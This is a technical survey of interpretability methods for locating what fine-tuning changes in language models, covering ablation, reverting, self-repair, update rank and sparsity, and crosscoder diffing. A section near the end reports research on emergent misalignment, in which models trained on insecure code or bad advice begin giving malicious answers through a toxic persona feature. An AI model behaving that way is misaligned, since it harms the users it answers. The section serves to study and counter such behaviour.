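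For a component that multiplies its input $x$ by its fine-tuned weights $W_{\text{ft}}$, the table shows what replaces the normal output, $W_{\text{ft}}\,x$, under each of four interventions.

| Intervention | Output used instead | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything the component writes |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over a set of texts | Whatever varies between those texts |
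| Resample ablation | Its output on another text | Whatever is specific to this text |
| Reverting | $W_{\text{pre}}\,x$ | Only what fine-tuning changed |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and zero ablation can push a model far from its usual activations. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to them because they preserve whatever is constant across the chosen texts, so the choice of texts matters. If every text is an arithmetic problem, mean ablation keeps any signal that the component writes on all arithmetic problems.

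Reverting is a milder intervention, because the component still processes the actual text with its pretrained weights. In the CLIP chart model described earlier, Liao and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed each attention head's combined value and output matrix by about 1 percent of its size. Zeroing that matrix would change it about a hundred times as much as reverting it.

### Direct effect, response and total effect

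The last step of a language model turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, called a logit. Since the stream is a sum, every component adds something to the right token's logit directly, and this amount is its direct effect. Its output also enters the input of later components, which may then write something different. Ablation measures the total effect, the change in the logit after all of them have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

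$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 on a logit, and ablation removes all of it. If later components compensate by adding 0.7, the logit falls by only 0.3, and the self-repair is $-0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7$. A ranking based only on ablation results would put this component below one with a direct effect of 0.4 and no self-repair.

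These numbers can arise in two different ways. A later component may be a backup that starts to produce the answer when the first one is ablated. Or it may be a suppressor that was cancelling part of the first component's output and has less to cancel after the ablation.

| Arrangement | | Ablated component | Later component | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Before | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
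| | After | 0 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Suppressor | Before | 1.0 | −0.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| | After | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The measured loss of 0.3 understates the component's role if a backup compensates for its removal, because the component contributes the full 1.0 in the intact model. If a suppressor instead offsets part of that contribution in the intact model, the two together add only 0.3, so the measured loss fairly measures what the model gains from having the component.

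### How much repair researchers have found

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each layer by resampling from 15 other prompts. When they ablated a middle attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. Together these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The later response tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. The repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing repair.

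Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, in several model families and on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. When they removed a head in a later layer, the components after it often compensated, though the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. For the same head, those components might restore almost none of its direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

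Part of the repair needs no later component at all. Just before the model computes its logits, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

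Suppose the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 1.0 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 1.02, so the logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1.0. In a test of one head in the small model Pythia-160M, resample ablation shrank the divisor on 91 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that, across models, rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

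They traced another part to a few MLP neurons that act as suppressors. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron in the last layer often restored a tenth of a head's direct effect by itself. But the repairing neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For the head they examined most closely in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens. A researcher therefore can't list the repairing neurons once and disable them for every prompt.

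### Backups or standing counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

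$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 percent of the response range. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so the sample is not representative. The experiment also covers only one task and one output token.

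Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition in unablated models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly reversed that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they varied the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction varied roughly in proportion. The pattern emerged during pretraining, so any fine-tuned version of these models probably has it too.

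The best-known case of backup behaviour is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary", and three attention heads do most of the copying. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and eight other heads increased their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. As a group, these eight were already contributing before the removal, although Gong, Lu and colleagues call such heads dormant. That fits Ahmad and colleagues' account. Of the ten heads Ahmad and colleagues could test in this circuit, seven also fit the account by following its straight-line rule, all with negative slopes.

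Even here, the list of backups isn't settled. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt about other people. Three of the heads usually counted as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main three were working, while another's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main three weren't working.

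### When the measured loss is too large

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, and only this damage measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts a value that disrupts later layers' computation, either because it fits a different text or because it conflicts with other components' outputs in a way the model wasn't trained to handle.

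To reduce spoofing, they replaced each component's output with the constant that does the least harm, which they found by gradient descent. For the median component on the names task in GPT-2 small, this optimal ablation caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. They argue that most of the damage under the usual methods came from spoofing. But optimal ablation does not remove self-repair. Later components can still respond while the constant is being optimized, so anything they restore lowers the measured loss.

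Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether ablation exaggerates the importance of blocks in image classifiers. For each block, they compared ordinary mean ablation with a control that made a change of the same size at the same place, but with its entries shuffled. In MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of block, the real ablation and the control did almost the same damage, so the small losses from removing single blocks mostly reflected how sensitive each position was to any disturbance. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention and MLP blocks, real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did, which shows that the test can detect a block whose content matters.

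Even without spoofing, zeroing a component can break a general ability that the skill depends on, as zeroing $a$ does in the two-weight network. Similarly, a model might need a head that reads digits to do arithmetic both before and after fine-tuning. A large effect from ablating that head would then not show where the new skill came from.

### What reverting avoids and what remains

Reverting largely avoids this last problem, because the component keeps what it stored in pretraining. It also disturbs the activations less, since the component's output changes by only $-\Delta x$. But the reverted model still combines weights that training never produced together. Later layers adapted to the component's fine-tuned output, and they now receive its pretrained output. If two layers changed in ways that cancel, as two weights did in the four-weight example, reverting only one does damage even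 though the pair contributed nothing to the skill. Reverting can also remove a general improvement, such as better tracking of objects in a text, that helps the new skill but isn't specific to it.

Reverting part of an update leaves later components active, and they can compensate for the loss, so a region that carries the skill can look dispensable. If this repair is proportional to the disturbance, the share restored is the same for a small update as for a large one. Similarly, a smaller disturbance makes normalization rescale the residual stream less, but the direct effect is also smaller. A backup that activated only after a large failure would be less of a problem, because reverting a small update might never trigger it.

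These predictions come from experiments on activations. None of those experiments reverted a fine-tuning update, so they don't directly measure how much self-repair follows a reversion. Liao and colleagues reverted updates in CLIP. They note that later computation can compensate for a weight edit, but they did not measure how much it compensated. The table gives their results for five fine-tuned models. The margin is again the correct class's lead over its closest rival.

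| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Points lost, attention changes reverted | Points lost, MLP changes reverted | Margin lost, attention changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 98.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Flowers | 99.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images | 97.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Aircraft | 74.3 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 97.4 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 1.4 |

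"Attention changes" here means the changes to the value and output weights. Reverting them reduced the margin on every task. On aircraft, the margin fell least but accuracy fell most. Many aircraft images probably had small margins to begin with, so a small drop was enough to change the answer, while the chart model's margins were large enough to absorb the loss. An ablation can therefore appear to do no damage because of the measure used, even without self-repair.

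Redundancy is another explanation. The attention changes and the MLP changes, each kept without the other, corrected many of the same errors made by the pretrained model. The errors that both sets corrected made up 79 percent of its errors on charts, 81 percent on satellite images and 25 percent on aircraft. If the MLP changes already supply enough of the skill, the rest of the model does not have to compensate when the attention changes are removed.

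Recording the later components' contributions before and after the reversion can distinguish redundancy from self-repair. Their contributions shift towards the right answer under self-repair but stay the same under pure redundancy, where the remaining changes are enough to produce that answer.

### Measuring around the repair

Measuring a component's direct effect avoids self-repair because the model stays intact. For an update, the corresponding measure is the direct effect of $\Delta x$, the part of the component's output that fine-tuning added. But many components work mainly through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so this measure would miss a skill that depends on changes in early layers.

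Another remedy is to ablate or revert a region while holding later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. After removing the three main heads in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads this way, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. They also froze the divisors in the normalization steps, which made the known backups easier to distinguish from other heads. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing normalization and avoiding zero ablation.

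Freezing everything downstream blocks repair, but it also stops later components from using the region's output, so only the direct effect is left. Freezing just a few components requires knowing which ones repair. It also doesn't distinguish the two arrangements in the earlier table, because holding the later component at its original output gives a loss of 1.0 in both.

Ablating the region and the later component together distinguishes a backup from a suppressor, because the loss is then 1.0 with a backup and 0.3 with a suppressor. In GPT-2 small, removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a factor of 14 for one group of components in small models trained to sort and reverse sequences, and Kousar and Zia found factors of 3.7 to 8.4 when they removed all blocks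 of one type. Testing components one at a time can evidently miss most of a group's effect.

A large joint effect is not always a sign of repair, though. When Kousar and Zia removed neighbouring pairs of blocks, shuffled changes of the same size and alignment reproduced most of the extra damage. Removing more heads can also do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the margin by 4.75 when they ablated the 26 heads of the names circuit, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads in the model. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so removing them too restored some of the margin.

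The other obstacle, as in the search for a mask, is the number of possible groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial search is guaranteed to account for all interactions. As a shortcut, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank heads by the increase. This takes two runs per head and found most of the known backups. On other tasks, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. For an update, the same procedure would mean reverting the suspected region, then looking for other changed regions whose reversion now harms performance more than before.

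A researcher can also revert only part of the way, using the weights

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} - c\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

and raising $c$ from 0 to 1. Partial reverting stays between two models that both work, unlike the experiment in which Zhu and colleagues amplified an RL update up to threefold, which they warn takes the model far outside the range it saw in training. A sudden bend in the loss would suggest a backup switching on, or a measure like accuracy reaching its limit.

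A straight line is harder to interpret because it can come from repair proportional to $c$ or from a weak component with no repair. In the example with a direct effect of 1.0, proportional repair would give a loss of 0.15 at $c = 0.5$ and 0.3 at $c = 1$, the same curve as a weak component without repair. Distinguishing the two also requires recording the contributions of later components at each step, on the logit scale because accuracy changes in jumps.

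Researchers can also narrow the intervention by position in the text. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) switches between pretrained and fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens within a single pass, to locate facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. Every component keeps running, and the experimenter can revert a layer only where the model processes a person's name, for example, or only where it produces the answer. This makes the reversion more precise, but it doesn't remove self-repair, because later layers and tokens can still respond to the change.

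## Why sparsity in weights is not sparsity in features

Masks, grafts and reversions all operate on individual weights, but a model rarely stores its concepts one per weight. Interpretability researchers describe these concepts, such as a language or a tone of voice, as features, which are directions in a layer's activations. According to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), researchers have extracted millions of such directions from language models. The number of weights a fine-tuning update changes doesn't determine how many features it affects, because changing very few weights can disturb every feature and changing every weight can affect only one.

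### One update in two bases

A direction's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, or basis. A step northeast has two nonzero coordinates on an ordinary map but only one if the axes are turned by 45 degrees. The entries of a weight matrix $W$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$, also depend on the basis. If we rotate the input axes by $Q$ and the output axes by $P$, the same operation has the matrix $PWQ^\top$, and the fine-tuning update $\Delta$ becomes $P\Delta Q^\top$. These rotations can change how many of the update's entries are zero, but they preserve its singular values (the strengths of its independent input-output patterns) and therefore its rank (the number of those patterns with nonzero strength).

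Take a matrix with $n = 4{,}096$ rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries, and an update of rank one:

$$\Delta = u v^\top$$

The update changes the output by $u\,(v \cdot x)$, so it adds $u$ in proportion to how much of the direction $v$ is in the input. If $v$ is the direction of a feature, the output stays the same for inputs with no component along $v$. But if every coordinate of $u$ and $v$ is $1/64$ or $-1/64$, every entry of $\Delta$ is $1/4096$ or $-1/4096$, so the update sparsity is zero. If we rotate the axes so that $u$ and $v$ each lie along the first axis, the same update has a single nonzero entry.

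Adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry of an $n \times n$ weight matrix $W$ changes only $1/n$ of its entries. But it changes the output by $\varepsilon x$ for every input $x$, so the update affects every feature.

| Update | Entries changed | Update sparsity | Rank | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $uv^\top$, original axes | 16.8 million | 0% | 1 | Those with a component along $v$ |
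| $uv^\top$, rotated axes | 1 | 99.99999% | 1 | Those with a component along $v$ |
| Diagonal | 4,096 | 99.98% | 4,096 | All |

The layer-normalization weights in real transformers act as diagonal matrices of this kind. They multiply each coordinate of the residual stream by its own number, so changing a few thousand of them could alter the next block's entire input. RL hardly changes these weights, but the example shows that the number of changed weights is a poor indicator of how broad an effect is.

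Rounding can also make a simple change look complicated. Suppose training adds $uv^\top$ to a matrix, and rounding then erases a random 90 percent of the entries. The stored update is sparse and almost certainly has full rank, because the missing entries break the rank-one structure. Its largest singular value is still about ten times the next largest. For the input $v$, the update changes the output by about $0.1u$, with a relative error of about 5 percent. The stored update therefore makes nearly the same change to one feature as the dense original, at a tenth of the strength.

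### One weight and many features

A model may have far more features than dimensions. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the extra features by letting feature directions overlap slightly instead of keeping them all at right angles. The overlap does limited harm if only a few features are active on any given text. One consequence is that most features are combinations of several neurons.

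To see what a single weight does in such a network, write the input as a sum of features, $x = \sum_k f_k d_k$, where $f_k$ is how active feature $k$ is and $d_k$ is its direction. Changing $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta x_j$ to $y_i$. If a later part of the network detects another feature $l$ along the direction $r_l$, the influence of feature $k$ on feature $l$ changes by

$$\delta \cdot d_{kj} \cdot r_{li}$$

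This change is zero only if feature $k$ has no component on input axis $j$ or feature $l$ has none on output axis $i$. A typical coordinate of a unit-length direction in 4,096 dimensions is $1/64$, so changing a weight by $\delta$ alters the connection between a typical pair of features by $\delta/4096$. With a million features on each side, one changed weight alters almost a trillion connections by a tiny amount.

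Changing mainly one connection between features requires coordinated changes to many weights, as in $uv^\top$. Other features also trigger this update, at around 1.6 percent of its strength, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/64$. These figures assume that features are spread over many coordinates. A feature that lies along a single axis would be easier to change by itself, so the result depends on which axes the network uses.

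### What the rank of an update shows

Rank does not depend on the axes, so it might seem a better measure than sparsity of how broad a change is. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in four RL models had an average rank of 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum. They conclude that RL changes a small subset of weights that can still span almost the whole space available to each matrix.

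Scattered changes should produce an update of nearly full rank, whatever the training taught. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, filled with random numbers at random positions, is likely to reach full rank once about 0.2 percent of its entries are nonzero, because by then few rows or columns are empty. RL usually changes a much larger share. The result shows that the stored updates are not exactly low-rank, but rounding a low-rank change could also produce nearly full rank.

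*Do We Need Adam?*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, instead measures effective rank, the number of directions needed to account for 99 percent of an update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). For Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was 88 percent of the maximum under AdamW and 26 percent under SGD. The figures were almost the same for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but the gap was narrower for a Llama model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 99 percent, because ordinary rank also counts directions with almost no energy.

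Sparsity may explain part of the low rank under SGD, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of nonzero entries. SGD changed about 0.01 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 1,700 entries, which limits the rank to about 41 percent of full rank. But this limit doesn't explain the low rank in the smaller model, where SGD changed 0.06 percent of the weights, enough for full rank. The count also leaves out changes below the $10^{-5}$ tolerance, which the rank calculation may include. If a few large changes held most of the energy, that would explain the low figures in both models.

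*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* compares several rank measures on the same updates and on random matrices of the same shape. One of them, stable rank, is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three rows are percentages of the maximum possible rank, and the last is a percentage of the energy.

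| Measure | SFT update | DPO update | Pretrained weights | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 97.3 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Directions that hold 90% of the energy | 54.1 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Energy in the strongest direction | 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The DPO update looks almost like noise by the first measure but is eight times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. A reader could conclude from the first row alone that fine-tuning changed everything a little, or from the third alone that it made a compact change.

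Rounding can lengthen the tail of weak directions in an update. The paper examined the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights. In the DPO and RL updates, respectively, 39 and 52 percent of the entries were exactly zero, but only 13 and 3 percent of the directions were stronger than anything simulated BF16 rounding could create. Most of the directions counted in the rank could therefore be rounding noise. Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank updates in models that were also stored in BF16, so those updates need the same check.

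A concentrated update does not necessarily teach a model a concentrated skill. In both models fine-tuned in the paper, the most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia text with the words of each document in random order, which teaches a model little beyond how common each word is. The strongest direction held 9 percent of that update's energy in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21 percent in a SmolLM2 model. The paper also reports a test in which the real post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B was replaced with one that had the same singular values but random directions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 to 5.8 percent, whereas the real update produces an instruction-tuned model that scores 64.5 percent with its own prompt format. The two updates have the same rank by every measure, so their different effects must come from their input and output directions.

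Those directions are sometimes interpretable. The LessWrong post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each update matrix to find out what a model learned. The method succeeded in 85 to 98 percent of cases for models trained on synthetic documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on transcripts from another model, which was close to the baseline. How well one direction per matrix summarizes what a model learned can therefore vary between training runs.

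### Comparing features directly

To find out which features fine-tuning changed, researchers have to compare activations as well as weights. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component, or latent, has a direction and ideally corresponds to one feature. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train such a dictionary on a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the dictionary too and examine how its features change.

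A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models at once. It reads the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and computes a single activity $f_j$ for each latent. It then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own direction for the latent:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{ft}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

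The vectors $b$ are constants. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is almost zero and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$ is not, the latent appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model, less than half a percent of the total. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand did not, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

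This looks like the feature-level version of a sparse update, but the count has its own measurement problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which a crosscoder can report a shared feature as new. Both come from the penalty in its training loss that keeps the dictionary sparse, which for each latent is proportional to

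$$f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's weak base-model direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activations, and the crosscoder minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the contribution it assigns. The best assigned contribution is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature that contributes 1.0 to the fine-tuned model and 0.2 to the base model is assigned 0.75 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model. It then counts as new, although the base model already had it at a fifth of the strength.

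In latent decoupling, two latents split one shared feature. A shared latent whose directions have length 1 in both models has a penalty of $2f_j$. A pair of latents, one for each model, has the same total penalty when both are active, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents with identical directions.

To detect these errors, they measured how well each latent that seemed unique to the chat model could explain the base model's activations. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 latents they tested failed. They then trained a crosscoder without the length penalty, using BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents in each batch. This removed most false positives and found more latents truly specific to the chat model.

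The latents from the second crosscoder also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they scored in each answer, the half of the latents most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 percent. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the difference between the models as the whole dictionary did. A short list of new features may therefore describe how a chat model begins an answer well, but describe the whole change incompletely.

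Even a correctly identified latent may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old concept that has become active on different texts. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

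*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler comparison, without a dictionary. The study ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. In 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including false facts about baking and risky financial advice, these averages contained clear hints about the training data. An AI agent given the results identified the broad purpose of 91 percent of the models after at most five interactions with them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent after up to fifty interactions.

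Averaging always gives one vector, so finding a single average direction is not by itself evidence of a compact change. If one matrix changes by $\Delta$ and its average input is $\bar{x}$, the average output changes by $\Delta\bar{x}$, however dense or high-rank $\Delta$ is. An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers reset the activations along this direction to the original model's values, the fine-tuned models predicted their training data less well in all three families tested, and predicted unrelated text better in two of them.

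The traces also depended on how narrow the training data was. Mixing in unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data weakened them considerably, and ordinary chat tuning left few or none. So these results don't show that fine-tuning in general can be described compactly in terms of features.

### Emergent misalignment as a compact change

In a more consequential case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model started to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A change in how the model writes code would not alone explain such a broad effect, so several groups looked for a feature that the narrow training might have strengthened.

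Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They ranked the latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, tested the top 1,000 by adding each one's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment. The most effective latent was active on text by toxic characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The latent was more active in every misaligned model they examined, including models trained on health, legal and car-repair advice.

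Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models misaligned up to 62 percent of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior.

Steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but fine-tuning may still have acted through other routes, as it did in the toxicity experiments with GPT-2. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested more directly whether fine-tuning acts through particular directions by removing them during training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions. The model had these directions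 before any misaligned fine-tuning. He then fine-tuned it while removing them from its residual stream on every pass. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

Nadaf's weight interventions were much less successful. When he removed the same directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6 percent, against 26.7 without the intervention. Three edits to the weights after training also failed to remove the misalignment. After one edit, about 97 percent of the activation pattern re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. A plausible explanation is that many different weight changes can produce the same activations, so blocking some leaves others available.

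The published misaligned models in this study used LoRA, whose low-rank corrections, like $uv^\top$, generally change every entry of a matrix. Separately trained models nonetheless shared a direction in their activations, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for the baseline. The weight change is dense, but much of its effect on behaviour can be described compactly in terms of features. An analyst who looked only for a sparse update might wrongly conclude that the change had no simple structure.

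The description is still partial. Wang and colleagues searched for the latents with the strongest effect on misalignment, so their ten latents do not cover everything that fine-tuning changed. Nadaf's intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the persona directions were not specific to the broad misalignment. His results come from a single model.

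### When the axes mean something

The neuron axes in an MLP block are not arbitrary. The block computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, but rotating the axes between the two matrices would mix the neurons before $\phi$ and generally change the result. A neuron is therefore a real unit of computation, and a feature may line up with it.

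This makes part of a weight's position meaningful. An entry of $W_{\text{in}}$ connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one neuron. The neuron is a fixed unit, but the stream's coordinates are close to arbitrary. In models that normalize the stream only by its length, we can fold the normalization weights into the matrices that follow and then rotate the stream. The model's output stays the same if we adjust every matrix that reads or writes the stream to match. In an attention head's value matrix, neither index of an entry refers to a fixed unit. The head itself is a unit, but we can rotate its internal dimensions, as in the experiment with rotated attention layers.

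Adam also treats each weight separately. Under plain SGD, rotating a weight matrix rotates its gradient in the same way, so training follows the same path in different coordinates, apart from rounding. Adam divides each entry's update by a running average of the size of that entry's gradient, so its updates depend on the axes. Pretraining with Adam could therefore encourage features to line up with coordinates, which would make the coordinates less arbitrary than the algebra suggests.

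But this doesn't justify inferring localized function from sparse updates, because updates are even sparser under SGD, which doesn't favor particular axes. The zeros come mainly from rounding, which depends on the coordinates the software uses to store the model. The model need not compute in those same coordinates.

Sparsity is more informative when the unchanged weights make up whole units. An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, each with 12,288 weights. If fine-tuning changes 1 percent of the block's weights at random positions, an average of about 123 weights change per neuron, and almost certainly every neuron is changed. If the same number of changes is concentrated in whole neurons, only about 143 neurons change and more than 14,000 stay exactly the same. Both updates are 99 percent sparse, but only the second narrows down where the new computation can be. An unchanged neuron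 still applies its old function, although its input may be different.

The same reasoning applies to an attention head if all its matrices are unchanged, and to a row of the embedding matrix, which belongs to one token. If fine-tuning changed only the row for a rare word, it could directly affect only texts containing that word. A row of an MLP's input matrix is meaningful because it belongs to one neuron, but a row of a value matrix is just one internal dimension of a head. The striped pattern that recurs across RL runs therefore does not correspond to a comparable unit.

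Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed nearly every weight matrix, so only counting the changes in each neuron and attention head would show whether RL left any of them completely unchanged.

Scattered weights can still matter to a behaviour if researchers select them by their effect on it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, selected a sparse set of weights this way and set them to zero before fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task, though they stress that such weights are necessary but not sufficient for a behaviour. They selected the weights using gradients measured on examples of the behaviour, and a list of changed weights does not contain that information.

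## Which tests would support a claim that a fine-tuned skill is localized

Showing that a fine-tuned skill is localized requires experiments that change the update and measure the effect, because a list of changed weights does not show where the skill is. The basic experiments are grafting and reverting, but either can mislead when used alone because different arrangements of the same changes can give the same result.

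### Redundant changes and changes that work together

Suppose fine-tuning changed two regions of a network, A and B. If the regions are redundant, the changes in either one alone produce the skill, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the skill needs both sets of changes, each region is necessary but neither is sufficient. The table gives the results of grafting and reverting A in these and other cases.

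| Arrangement | Does grafting A give the skill? | Does reverting A remove the skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Yes | Yes |
| Either A or B is enough | Yes | No |
| A and B are both needed | No | Yes |
| Any two of A, B and C are enough | No | No |
| A plays no part | No | No |

Tests on A alone cannot distinguish a region that works with either of two partners from a region that does nothing.

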